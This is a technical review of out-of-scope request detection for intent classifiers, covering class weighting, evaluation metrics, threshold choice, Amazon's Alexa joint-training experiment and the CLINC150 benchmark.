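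In large networks, the effect of weighting one class more heavily may fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the networks favoured the more heavily weighted class, but after 1,000 passes through the data this preference had disappeared for most weights. Networks trained with different weights gave the same label to 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, behaved similarly.

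Their explanation is that weights matter only when a model must accept one error to avoid another. A large network can avoid this trade-off by classifying every training example correctly. Theorists have proved that further training then moves a linear network's boundary towards the widest gap between the classes. The position of that gap depends on where the examples lie, which weights do not change. This also explains why removing examples from one class did have a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's tests.

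*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated much of this work. The differently weighted cat-and-dog networks converged after about 230 passes. A simple linear model that could not separate its two classes kept favouring the heavier one, as the explanation predicts. In both studies, L2 regularization, a penalty on large network parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting. But when Vo made one class scarce in training, weighting did not correct the imbalance, with or without the penalty. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) found that, on synthetic data, no choice of weight made the error rates of the two classes equal beyond a certain degree of overparameterization.

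Weighting the loss still has an effect early in training, and developers can use it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had learned all four about equally well by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting changes the order in which a network learns the distinctions but not the solution it eventually reaches.

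Kim and Kim's procedure is less exposed to this problem than these experiments might suggest. They trained for 50 passes and kept the parameters from the pass that scored best on development data, which is a form of early stopping. They also set L from the measured FAR, so L needs to have some effect, but that effect doesn't have to match the theory.

A developer can also avoid the issue by applying the factor after training. Adding ln 3.5, or about 1.25, to the raw score of the reject class multiplies its odds against every domain by 3.5. This is a simple form of logit adjustment, which *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) lists among the leading alternatives to weighting. The adjustment is only as reliable as the network's probabilities, which are often poor on unfamiliar requests.

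### What each measure leaves out

Some measures of the trade-off are based on the ROC curve, which plots the share of in-scope utterances accepted against the FAR as the threshold varies.

| Measure | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a fixed FAR | Share of all utterances handled correctly at the target FAR | The split between misrouting and false rejection; results at other targets |
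| Equal error rate | Error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal | Misrouting; results at the lower FAR a product may need |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | Chance that a random out-of-scope utterance looks more suspicious than a random in-scope one | Misrouting; results at any particular threshold |
| False positives at 95% true positives | FAR when FRR is 5%, if "positive" means in scope | Misrouting; results at any other FRR |
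| Out-of-scope recall | 1 − FAR | FRR and misrouting |
| Out-of-scope F1 | Harmonic mean of out-of-scope recall and the share of rejections that are correct | Misrouting between domains; the separate error rates |
| Correct classification against FAR | Share of in-scope utterances accepted and routed correctly, at every FAR | The split between misrouting and false rejection; the traffic mix |

The last measure is the most useful for choosing an operating point. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, introduced it for image recognition as the open-set classification rate curve, or OSCR. With CCR for the correct classification rate on its vertical axis, overall accuracy is

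accuracy = (1 − P(o)) · CCR + P(o) · (1 − FAR)

A developer who knows what share of requests are out of scope can calculate accuracy at every point on the curve. At a fixed false acceptance rate (FAR), the system with the highest correct classification rate (CCR) also has the highest accuracy, whatever that share is.

The curve can fall steeply at low FARs, so a result at one FAR doesn't show how well a method works at a lower one. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it with characters from the Devanagari script as outside inputs. With a confidence threshold that let through 10% of the Devanagari characters, the network accepted and correctly classified 90% of the digits. With a threshold that let through 1%, that share fell to 8%. A network with a reject class, trained on Latin letters as outside examples, did about as well at 10%, with 93% of the digits,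 but was still usable at 1%, with 75%.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that researchers usually plot the false acceptance rate (FAR) on a logarithmic scale, because most applications need few false acceptances. Some curves stop before they reach low FARs. This can happen when a network gives many outside inputs a probability that rounds to 1, because no threshold can then reject them without rejecting every other input too.

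AUROC, the most common measure, doesn't reflect whether accepted requests go to the right place. Franc and colleagues built an artificial example with three known classes and required each detector to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of outside ones. With a detector that used only g(x), the ideal score for separating known from outside inputs, the AUROC was 0.88 and the classifier mislabeled 15.7% of the accepted known inputs. Combining g(x) with r(x) left the AUROC at 0.88 but reduced those errors to 13.3%. A detector based on r(x) alone could not meet the requirements.

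The same paper criticises OSCR for ignoring how many known inputs a system rejects. That objection applies to a version of the curve that divides by the number of accepted known inputs. Dhamija and colleagues divide by the total number of known inputs, so the score falls each time the system rejects a known request that the classifier would have routed correctly.

The same metric name can also refer to different quantities. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat known inputs as the positive class, while others treat outside inputs as the positive class. "False positives at 95% true positives" therefore means the FAR at an FRR of 5% in the first group of papers, and the FRR at a FAR of 5% in the second.

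*Design Considerations for Hypothesis Rejection Modules in Spoken Language Understanding Systems* (Alok, Gupta and Ananthakrishnan, 2022), a paper from Amazon, defines "FAR" differently again, as the number of wrong interpretations the system accepts, including misrouted in-scope requests, divided by the size of the whole test set. By that definition, the assistant's FAR was 10.9% without a rejection step and 4.5% with one, at an FRR of 2.5%. These figures describe the user's experience well, but they are not comparable with Kim and Kim's target of 6%, which is a share of out-of-scope utterances only. The paper's "F1" is also unusual because it is the harmonic mean of the two error rates, so lower is better. A system that never rejects would get the best possible score, zero, because its FRR is zero.

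### Traffic mix and the price of an error

The assistant in the earlier worked example routes 90% of in-scope utterances correctly, with an FRR of 5% and a FAR of 6%. If half of its traffic were out of scope instead of 16%, most of its other figures would change, even though the system stayed the same.

| | 16% out of scope | 50% out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| False acceptances per 10,000 utterances | 96 | 300 |
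| False acceptances as a share of accepted requests | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| Out-of-scope F1 | 85% | 94% |

Accuracy is higher in the second column because this assistant is better at rejecting out-of-scope utterances (94% correct) than at routing in-scope ones (90%), and that column has a larger share of out-of-scope utterances. But an accepted request there is also five times as likely to be one the assistant cannot serve. A test set with a large out-of-scope share can therefore make a system look better on accuracy and F1 than it would on real traffic. Franc and colleagues avoided measures that depend on this share in their image experiments, because out-of-distribution images made up an unrealistically large part of the benchmark, in some cases more than half.

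Choosing an operating point also requires judging how bad each type of error is. Suppose a stricter threshold would lower the FAR from 6% to 3% and raise the FRR from 5% to 7%, and that the newly refused in-scope requests would all have gone to the right domain. Per 10,000 utterances with 16% out of scope, the change prevents 48 false acceptances and adds 168 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than 168/48 = 3.5 times as bad as a false rejection. With 50% out of scope, it prevents 150 and adds 100, so it is worthwhile if a false acceptance is more than two-thirds as bad. If some of the newly refused in-scope requests would have been misrouted anyway, the stricter threshold is more worthwhile than calculated here.

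A FAR limit implicitly sets how much a false acceptance counts relative to a false rejection. In the optimal rule, this relative weight is 1 + m/P(o). A developer who calculates it and finds that one false acceptance counts as much as 20 false rejections may want a looser limit.

The rejection rule should also account for misrouting. Suppose refusing an in-scope request has a loss of 1, any wrong action has a loss of 2, and a correct rejection has no loss. If "play Frozen" has a 0.55 probability of leading to a wrong action and a 0.9 probability of being in scope, acting has an expected loss of 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The assistant should therefore refuse or, better, ask which one the user meant. If a wrong action has a loss of only 1, the expected loss from acting falls to 0.55, and acting is better than refusing.

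The same trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections rarely suits a whole assistant, since missing a request for an emergency call is far worse than missing a request for a joke. Alok and colleagues compared a single rejection module for the whole system with one module per domain. The error rates were nearly the same, but separate modules allowed a different operating point for each domain.

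### Sampling error and the choice of threshold

A measured FAR is an estimate from a limited number of out-of-scope examples. If the n examples are independent and the true rate is f, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 · √(f(1 − f)/n). For a FAR of 6%, that is 1.5 percentage points either way with 1,000 examples and 0.3 points with 21,000, roughly the number in Kim and Kim's test set for 21 domains. With 1,000 examples, the difference between a FAR of 5% and one of 6% is ten utterances. Adding in-scope utterances to the test set doesn't reduce the margin, because the FAR is calculated only from out-of-scope ones. The margin also doesn't cover the risk that future out-of-scope requests will differ in kind from those tested.

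The same uncertainty affects the threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the usual practice of choosing the threshold at which the measured rate of the serious error just meets the limit. The true error rate exceeded the limit in about half of the 1,000 simulated datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the measurement over several parts of the data, did no better.

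Their remedy is to keep n examples of the protected class, here out-of-scope utterances, out of training. The developer sorts them by the classifier's score and picks a threshold that lets through somewhat fewer than the limit allows. If a threshold lets j held-out examples through, the chance that its true FAR exceeds T is at most the probability of j or fewer successes in n trials that each succeed with probability T. To be 95% sure of a true FAR below 6%, a developer with 1,000 held-out examples should let no more than 47 through, a measured FAR of 4.7%. With 21,000 examples, a measured FAR of about 5.7% is low enough. The stricter threshold causes some extra false rejections, so a larger sample reduces false rejections as well as improving the FAR estimate.

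A very small sample is not enough to establish that a threshold keeps false acceptances within the limit. If the threshold's true false-acceptance rate equals the limit T, it will still reject all n held-out unfamiliar requests with probability (1 − T)^n. Establishing a limit of 5% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 examples, and a limit of 1% takes at least 299.

The threshold should not be set on the same data used to compute the final score. A developer who tries many thresholds on the test set and keeps the best one has partly fitted the system to chance features of that set, which new traffic will not share. Kim and Kim set each model's threshold on the test data to give all models the same FAR, which makes them easy to compare. With one threshold per model and about 21,000 out-of-scope examples, the distortion is probably small, but the resulting accuracies still depend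 on thresholds that nobody could have chosen without the test data. The same practice would be much riskier on a test set with a few hundred out-of-scope examples.

A change in the kind of outside input is a bigger danger. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested an image detector called ODIN on a network trained on ten kinds of object, using one threshold that rejected 5% of the known images. ODIN wrongly accepted 4% of the outside images from one collection, 11% from a second and 51% from a third, which consisted of house numbers. When they set the threshold of another detector, SNGP, using the house numbers themselves, it accepted about 5% of them and rejected about 5% of the known images. When they set it using a separate collection of outside images, as a developer would have to, SNGP accepted fewer than 1% of the house numbers but rejected 16% of the known images. They recommend choosing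 one threshold using data kept out of the final evaluation and applying it to every test set.

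## An experiment on Alexa data: joint training with a target false acceptance rate

In 2018, Amazon researchers Joo-Kyung Kim and Young-Bum Kim used Alexa requests to test whether one network trained both to classify and to reject does better than two separate models. They compared the two designs at six false acceptance rates (FARs) chosen in advance. Their best joint system was more accurate at all six, by 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points. The rejection head accounts for little of that gain, and the shared representation is only one of several possible causes of the rest.

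Young-Bum Kim explained the idea in a post for Amazon, which Eponymous Pickle's *Is an Utterance Relevant to a Conversation?* (2019) quotes. A second classifier just for out-of-domain requests seemed "intrinsically inefficient" to Kim, because the features that help a network recognise requests inside a domain probably also help it recognise those outside. A classifier trained only on supported requests may never learn the features it needs to recognise unsupported ones, as the image experiments with cats and dogs showed. Kim's argument is more plausible for the Alexa network, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled out-of-scope examples.

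### Two tasks from Alexa's logs

In the first task, the network had to assign each utterance to one of 21 Alexa domains or reject it. For instance, "What's the weather this weekend in Orlando" belongs to Weather, and "Get me a ride to Seattle airport" belongs to BookingAndReservations. In the second task, the choices were 1,500 frequently used skills, out of more than 40,000 that outside developers had built by then. "What does a peacock say" belongs to the ZooKeeper skill. Kim and Kim randomly sampled annotated utterances from the logs of real users. The utterances averaged just under six words.

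| Data | In scope | Out of scope | Out-of-scope share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 domains, training | 712,000 | 255,000 | 26% |
| 21 domains, development | 112,000 | 17,000 | 13% |
| 21 domains, test | 112,000 | 21,000 | 16% |
| 1,500 skills, training | 372,000 | 381,000 | 51% |
| 1,500 skills, development | 103,000 | 35,000 | 25% |
| 1,500 skills, test | 105,000 | 35,000 | 25% |

The paper lists the skills test set total as 104,000, but the two parts add up to 140,000, so the printed total probably has two digits swapped.

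The samples contain only unique utterances, so a request that thousands of customers make in the same words counts as much as a sentence that one person said once. The error rates could therefore be quite different for Alexa's actual traffic, where common requests make up a larger share.

The labels in the skills task are also less clear-cut. "Find me the recipe for world's best lasagna" belongs to the skill AllRecipes, and a network that picks another recipe skill gets no credit, although the user might be just as happy. Kim and Kim don't specify whether a request for one of the other 38,500 or so skills counts as out of scope. If such requests count, many of the out-of-scope examples resemble supported requests. If the examples are mostly abandoned sentences and garbled speech, they are probably easier to reject.

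### One network with two outputs

The network first turns each word into a list of 150 numbers. A hundred of these come from GloVe, a table of word vectors computed in advance from Wikipedia and news text. The other 50 come from two small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. One processes the word's letters forwards and the other backwards. The letters give the network information about a word even when it is rare or misspelled.

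Two larger LSTMs then process the words of the utterance, again one in each direction, forming a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM). Each ends with a summary of 100 numbers, and the two summaries together form the shared representation of the utterance.

Two small networks use this representation. The domain classifier gives a probability to each domain and to a reject class, while the rejection head gives a probability to "in scope" and "out of scope". For each utterance, the loss is

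loss = domain loss + α × rejection loss

Each loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the output gave to the correct label. If the classifier gives the right domain a probability of 80% and the head gives "in scope" 90%, the two losses are 0.223 and 0.105. Kim and Kim tried values of α from 0, which gives the head's loss no weight, to 0.05. With α at 0.05, the head adds only 0.005 to the total in this example.

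The head also gets no new information from its labels, because the correct output (Weather, Music or the reject class) already determines whether an utterance is in scope. The head adds extra emphasis on that distinction. It seems to have an effect only during training, because the decision rule in the paper uses the domain classifier alone. The system rejects an utterance if the reject class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

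The separate system has two BiLSTMs, one for the detector and one for a domain classifier that has trained only on in-scope utterances.

### Adjusting the weight after each epoch

Kim and Kim call the FAR a "satisficing" metric, meaning it only has to be good enough. They weight out-of-scope examples by L (λ in their notation) and in-scope examples by 2 − L, and apply these weights to the whole loss, including the head's part. The right L differs between datasets, so they search for it during training, a method they call dynamic class weighting.

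L starts at 1, so both kinds of example count equally. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the procedure measures the FAR on the development data. If the FAR is above the target, the procedure raises L by a step, initially 0.1; otherwise it lowers L by the same step. L must stay between 0 and 2. Whenever the network meets the target after missing it in the previous epoch, the procedure halves the step so that L settles.

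Here is an invented run with a target of 6%. The paper doesn't specify whether the halving comes before or after the change in L, so the order used in the table, with the halving first, is an assumption.

| Epoch | L | FAR on development data | Target met | Step | Next L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.8% | No | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 8.0% | No | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 6.8% | No | 0.1 | 1.30 |
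| 4 | 1.30 | 5.7% | Yes | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6.2% | No | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 5.6% | Yes | 0.025 | 1.275 |
| 7 | 1.275 | 5.9% | Yes | 0.025 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 6.1% | No | 0.025 | 1.275 |

The step stays the same in epoch 7 because the network had already met the target in epoch 6. Kim and Kim choose the one of the 50 epochs with the "best score", but they don't define that score. This matters a little, because an early epoch with a low L could have the highest accuracy and still miss the target.

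The same step in L has a larger effect when L is higher. The relative weight of an out-of-scope example is L/(2 − L), which rises from 1 to 1.22 when L goes from 1 to 1.1, but from 9 to 19 when L goes from 1.8 to 1.9. The step size also never increases. After five halvings it is about 0.003, so L can move by at most 0.125 in the next 40 epochs. If the network responds less to class weights as training continues, as Byrd and Lipton observed, the procedure may be unable to change L fast enough to compensate. However, Kim and Kim tried other starting values for the step and found no significant differences.

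### How the procedure compares with standard constrained training

The usual way to train under a constraint also raises a multiplier until the model meets the constraint, but it changes the multiplier in proportion to how far the model is from meeting it. *L₀onie* (2022), a paper about compressing neural networks to a size budget, uses this rule. In the invented run above, the network misses the target by 3.8 points in the first epoch and 0.2 points in the fifth, so the standard rule would make the first change 19 times as large as the later one. Kim and Kim's rule depends only on whether the network met the target, so it needs the halving because its changes don't shrink automatically near the limit.

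The two methods do have a similar way of handling a rate that a network cannot train on directly. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) uses a smooth stand-in for such a rate only where training needs a gradient, because a model trained with the stand-in throughout may miss the real limit or be stricter than necessary. *L₀onie* likewise trains the network's weights on a smooth stand-in but updates the multiplier from the true quantity. Kim and Kim similarly train the network on an ordinary loss and update L from the measured FAR.

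Kim and Kim give up the guarantees of related methods. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* proves that its method comes close to the best solution and satisfies the real constraints, assuming that each intermediate training problem can be solved. The result may be a random mixture of models, with at most two models when there is a single constraint. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) finishes training at each value of the multiplier before changing it, and tightens the limit to allow for sampling error. Kim and Kim change L after a single epoch, leave no such margin and keep one model. This takes much less computation, but they acknowledge that a network can meet the target on the development data and miss it on the test data.

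Another difference could matter to anyone reusing the method. In the standard approach, the multiplier stops at zero once the constraint no longer binds. Kim and Kim's L keeps falling as long as the FAR is below the target, and can fall well below 1. A network that already has a FAR of 2% under a limit of 6% would then learn to accept more and more out-of-scope requests, even after this began to reduce accuracy. In effect, the procedure pushes the FAR towards the target, even from below. This probably did no harm in the Alexa experiments, because the network's FAR without weighting was above every target.

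Finding class weights that meet an error limit has theoretical support. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) shows how, under certain conditions, a problem that limits the error rates of individual classes can be solved as a class-weighted problem.

The most similar later work is in image recognition. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) also train a classifier and a detector together and adjust multipliers after each epoch. But they limit the false rejection rate (FRR) and the classification error, and minimize the FAR within those limits rather than setting a target for it. This suits a product that must limit how often it refuses supported requests.

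Their method, WOODS, doesn't need labelled out-of-scope examples, only known examples with labels and a pile of unlabelled inputs from a deployed system. If a share π of the pile is outside the label set, the detector accepts

(1 − π) · (1 − FRR) + π · FAR

of it. With π at 16% and the FRR held at 5%, this is 79.8% plus 0.16 times the FAR, so the only way to accept less of the pile is to lower the FAR. An assistant's request log is just such a pile. On a collection of photographs in 100 classes, WOODS had a FAR 48 points lower, at an FRR of 5%, than a strong method that used only known images. Compared with a method that trained on a separate collection of outside images, it was 7 points lower.

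Katz-Samuels and colleagues conjecture that having to classify well also keeps the detector from fitting chance features of its training data, which would be an argument for joint training. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) included their method, WOODS, in an evaluation on plant images.

### Where the gain came from

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the main versions of the system. For versions with a rejection head, it shows the result for the best of the four values of α.

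| System | 21 domains, FAR 6% | 5.5% | 5% | 1,500 skills, FAR 2% | 1.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 85.69 | 84.68 | 83.70 | 77.50 | 75.40 | 72.41 |
| Joint, reject class only | 89.20 | 88.73 | 88.27 | 78.19 | 76.48 | 74.10 |
| Joint, with rejection head | 89.33 | 88.94 | 88.43 | 78.37 | 76.97 | 74.34 |
| Joint, dynamic weighting, no head | 90.67 | 90.52 | 90.26 | 79.18 | 78.26 | 76.74 |
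| Joint, dynamic weighting and head | 90.71 | 90.61 | 90.38 | 79.34 | 78.91 | 77.32 |

On the 21 domains at a FAR of 6%, the full system gained 5.02 points over the separate models. Most of the gain, 3.51 points, came from moving to a joint network with a reject class. Dynamic weighting added 1.47 points and the head added 0.04. On the skills at a FAR of 1%, the full system gained 4.91 points. The joint network contributed 1.69 of these, but most came from dynamic weighting, which added 2.64, and the head added 0.58.

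Stricter targets made the differences in accuracy larger. When the target on the 21 domains went from 6% to 5%, the separate models lost 2 points of accuracy, the joint network lost 0.9 and the weighted network without a head lost 0.4.

The choice of encoder also clearly affected the results. Kim and Kim built joint networks that replaced the BiLSTM with either a convolutional network, which detects patterns in groups of three to five words, or a sum of the word vectors. On the 21 domains, with a target false acceptance rate of 6%, the BiLSTM beat the convolutional network by about 0.6 points, more than the rejection head contributed. The network that summed the word vectors scored almost 2 points below the BiLSTM.

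### What a lower FAR costs

With equal weights and no target FAR, the joint network with a reject class had an accuracy of 91.06% and a FAR of 9.75% on the 21 domains. On the skills, its accuracy was 80.65% and its FAR was 3.62%. The lower FAR on the skills may partly reflect the training data, half of which was out of scope. This made the odds of a request being out of scope about 3 times as high in training as in the test set for the skills, compared with 1.9 times for the 21 domains.

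Accuracy here includes correct rejections, so the fall in accuracy understates how many supported requests the assistant stops serving. The mix of traffic in the test sets allows a rough calculation of both effects per 10,000 utterances.

| Per 10,000 utterances | 21 domains, FAR from 9.75% to 6% | 1,500 skills, FAR from 3.62% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances avoided | 60 | 65 |
| Correctly routed requests lost, with a confidence threshold | 245 | 720 |
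| Correctly routed requests lost, with dynamic weighting | 100 | 455 |

On the 21 domains, a threshold lost about four correctly served requests for each false acceptance it avoided, and dynamic weighting lost fewer than two. On the skills, the threshold lost 11 and dynamic weighting lost 7, so even dynamic weighting makes sense there at a target of 1% only if the developer considers a false acceptance several times as bad as failing to serve a request. Adding the head to dynamic weighting reduces the loss on the skills from about 7 requests to about 6.

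### The rejection head

On the 21 domains with dynamic weighting, accuracy at a FAR of 6% was 0.04 percentage points higher with the head. That is about 50 of 133,000 test utterances, a difference chance could easily produce. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than Kim and Kim's conclusion that training a detector alongside the classifier "noticeably helps" accuracy.

The best value of α also varies from column to column, and it appears to have been chosen using the test scores, whereas a developer would have to choose α beforehand. Averaging the results over all four values is fairer. On that average, the head with dynamic weighting adds less than 0.01 points on the 21 domains at 6% and 0.43 points on the skills at 1%.

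Still, the networks with a head beat the matching network without one in 39 of the 48 combinations of task, target, weighting and α, tied in two and lost in seven. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases are not independent. A network without dynamic weighting has no target during training, so one trained network can supply the results for all three targets, and all the networks with a head are compared with the same few networks without one. If one of those few started from unlucky initial weights, every comparison with it would favor the head.

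Five of the seven losses occurred on the skills without dynamic weighting. At all three targets, the largest α did worse there than training without a rejection head, such as 73.97% against 74.10% at a FAR of 1%. Too much emphasis on rejection may leave the model less capacity to tell 1,500 skills apart, although a difference of 0.13 points could also be chance. Kim and Kim report no joint results for α above 0.05, so a head with substantial influence on the representation remains untested.

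The caption of the results table for the 21 domains almost certainly gives the wrong values for α. It lists 0 for the separate models and 1 for all the others, but the table has 1 for the separate models and 0 to 0.05 for the joint ones. The table's values fit a footnote explaining that α doesn't need to be low when the detector is trained alone.

### Why the separate models did worse

The largest step on the 21 domains is from separate models to a joint network with a reject class, and Kim and Kim attribute it to how closely related the two tasks are. But this step changes at least three things at once: the two tasks share a representation, the domain classifier trains on out-of-scope examples, and a single decision replaces two in a row.

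Any of these could help. In the separate system, the domain classifier is not trained on the 255,000 out-of-scope utterances in the dataset. It could learn from them, for instance, that "play" is weak evidence for music when the rest of the sentence has nothing to do with songs. The classifier also has to pick a domain for every utterance the detector accepts, even if none fits.

Kim and Kim rejected low-confidence predictions to bring each model to exactly the target FAR on the test set, but they do not explain whether the separate system used its detector's confidence or its domain classifier's. The comparison is reasonable if it used the detector's. Using the domain classifier's would have seriously handicapped the separate system, since a classifier without out-of-scope training can be very confident about requests it has no label for.

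One result suggests that the separate BiLSTMs were a weak baseline on the 21 domains. At a FAR of 6%, they reached 85.69%, while the joint network that only adds up word vectors, and so ignores word order, reached 87.28%. Sharing a representation seems unlikely to more than make up for ignoring word order. Access to out-of-scope examples, or a poorly placed threshold, would more easily explain the joint network's lead. On the skills, the separate BiLSTMs did better, with 77.50% against 74.07% at a FAR of 2%.

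Three more systems would have settled much of this. The first would have kept two separate networks but given the domain classifier a reject class, and comparing it with the joint network would have shown what sharing contributes. The second would have multiplied the detector's probability that a request is in scope by the classifier's probability for each domain, which turns two decisions into one without any shared training. The third would have used dynamic weighting on the separate detector. Only the joint networks used dynamic weighting, so the full gap of 5 points overstates what joint training achieves by itself.

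### Weighting during training or adjustment afterwards

The gain from dynamic weighting is easier to interpret because the architecture stays the same, but the two versions reach the target FAR in different ways. The unweighted network uses a confidence threshold alone to go from 9.75% to 6%. That is the wrong rule for this goal because it also rejects requests that are merely ambiguous between two domains. The weighted network gets most of the way to the target through its reject class and may need only a small correction from the threshold.

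So the improvement could come from the better decision rule and not from anything the network learned. One could test this by applying logit adjustment to the unweighted network, raising the score of its reject class until the FAR is 6%. If accuracy were then near 90.67%, dynamic weighting would be unnecessary, and a developer could change the target without training another network.

Kim and Kim don't report this test or results for a network with a fixed weight. They argue correctly that the right weight is hard to know in advance, but a developer can try five or six values and keep the one that does best on the development data. They also don't report their networks' final values of L, which others could have used as a starting point.

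All the results appear to come from single training runs, without confidence intervals. Steps of 1.5 points or more are too large to be sampling error in test sets of this size, but variation between runs could still contribute to them, because networks with the same design differ somewhat depending on their random starting values. In *Enhancing Out-Of-Domain Utterance Detection with Data Augmentation Based on Word Embeddings*, Feng and Lin (2019) repeated each experiment 30 times, with a different random sample of out-of-scope examples in each run. They used only 300 to 1,000 such examples per classifier. Results probably vary less with Amazon's hundreds of thousands, but only repeated runs would show by how much.

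### How the press reported the results

The false acceptance rates of 1 to 6% in the Alexa experiments were targets that the researchers set. Young-Bum Kim writes in a post for Amazon that they chose "a series of performance targets" which both systems had to meet. Hearn's *Amazon Alexa is learning how to recognize silly questions and strange wording* describes false acceptance as something Alexa does and then quotes Kim as saying, "In our experiments, that rate ranged from 1 to 6 percent," which reads like a measurement of how often Alexa makes the mistake. Before any target was applied, the network's own rates were 9.75% and 3.62%, but these also came from an experimental model tested on a sample of unique utterances. The paper gives no error rate for Alexa as customers used it.

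Hearn also attributes a rise in accuracy from 83.7% to 90.4% to the skills data, but those figures are for the 21 domains at a FAR of 5%, as VentureBeat correctly reports. The weaker model was a baseline that the researchers built for comparison, but VentureBeat calls it "the existing system", which suggests that Amazon was replacing something already in Alexa.

Both articles repeat the post's claim of an average improvement of about 6%, but the post doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. The figure could be the best joint system's average lead of 5.9 points across the three targets for the 21 domains, or its average relative gain of 5.8% across all six targets. A reader would naturally assume it was the average lead in points across all six targets, which was 4.6.

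The post also describes the training slightly differently, with the researchers retraining the network for each target until it "met the target rate precisely". In the paper, L changes within a single run of 50 epochs, and the match is exact because the researchers set the threshold on the test data afterwards.

### Later use

Nobody seems to have published a replication, and an exact one would require Amazon's private data. Researchers who cite the study have mostly taken up its simplest component, the extra class for out-of-domain requests. *OutFlip* (2021), a paper on generating out-of-domain examples, lists the study among methods that add such a class to an intent classifier. Feng and Lin mention dynamic weighting, but their own classifier only adds a reject class. With few out-of-scope examples, their classifier wrongly accepted between 9% and 35% of out-of-scope sentences, depending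 on the dataset. Choosing examples with a more varied vocabulary lowered the rate in all four datasets, for example from 17.0% to 14.4% for a classifier of programming questions.

*Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (2019) shares Shen and colleagues' doubts about training on out-of-scope examples, and adds that suitable ones are hard to collect. That difficulty may be the main obstacle to using the method elsewhere. Amazon could draw on the logs of a popular product and pay for annotation. But its training and test examples came from the same kind of log, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would handle a new type of unsupported request.

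At least one later Amazon domain classifier could also reject requests. Amazon Science's *Adapting Alexa to regional language variations* describes a system for moving Alexa to a new country with a familiar language, which can label a request "out of domain". Another Alexa team used a different method to decide whether a request needed outside knowledge. According to Amazon Science's *Alexa AI team discusses NeurIPS workshop best paper award*, customers can ask an open-ended assistant anything, so it is hard to collect enough out-of-domain examples to train a two-way classifier. The team's method, REDE, instead combines an adapted representation with an estimate of how densely familiar examples surround a request.

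Some recent designs drop joint training. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (2026) puts a separate out-of-scope detector in front of the classifier. Requests that pass go to a small language model that picks the broad domain, then to another that picks the intent. The argument for this design is that each part has a simpler task. Young-Bum Kim, by contrast, thought it wasteful to learn detection and classification separately.

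## What public benchmarks show, and how their design shapes the answer

Amazon's Alexa data are private, so researchers usually compare rejection methods on public datasets. CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues released in 2019, is the standard dataset with purpose-written out-of-scope queries. In their tests, the system that detected these queries best still accepted a third of them. Some recent papers report detection scores above 90%. The methods have improved, but many researchers have also switched to a kind of test on which high scores are easier to reach.

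### How Larson and colleagues built CLINC150

Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write queries for an assistant. They grouped the first batch into 150 intents, such as bank transfers and jokes, across 10 domains, and then collected more queries for each intent. The finished dataset, whose repository is *oos eval*, has 22,500 in-scope queries and 1,200 out-of-scope ones.

Some of the out-of-scope queries are mistakes that workers wrote for one of the 150 intents but that matched none of them. The others came from prompts about topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt to keep them varied. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope. The rest matched one of the intents, which is easy to do by accident when there are 150. Separating in-scope from out-of-scope queries took expert knowledge of all the intents, and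 Larson and colleagues describe such data as expensive to produce.

Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. There are also 100 out-of-scope queries for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and a variant of the dataset has 250 out-of-scope queries for training. All of a worker's in-scope queries are in the same split, so a classifier can't score well just by having seen that worker's phrasing in training.

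### A reject class, a threshold and a separate detector

Larson and colleagues tested seven classifiers, of which BERT was the most accurate on in-scope queries. They tried a reject class, a confidence threshold and a separate detector. The data available to train the detector had 15,000 in-scope queries and only 250 out-of-scope ones, so they either cut the in-scope queries to 1,000 or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples. The false acceptance rate (FAR) in the table is 100% minus the out-of-scope recall they report.

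| BERT with | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Reject class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% | 40.8% |
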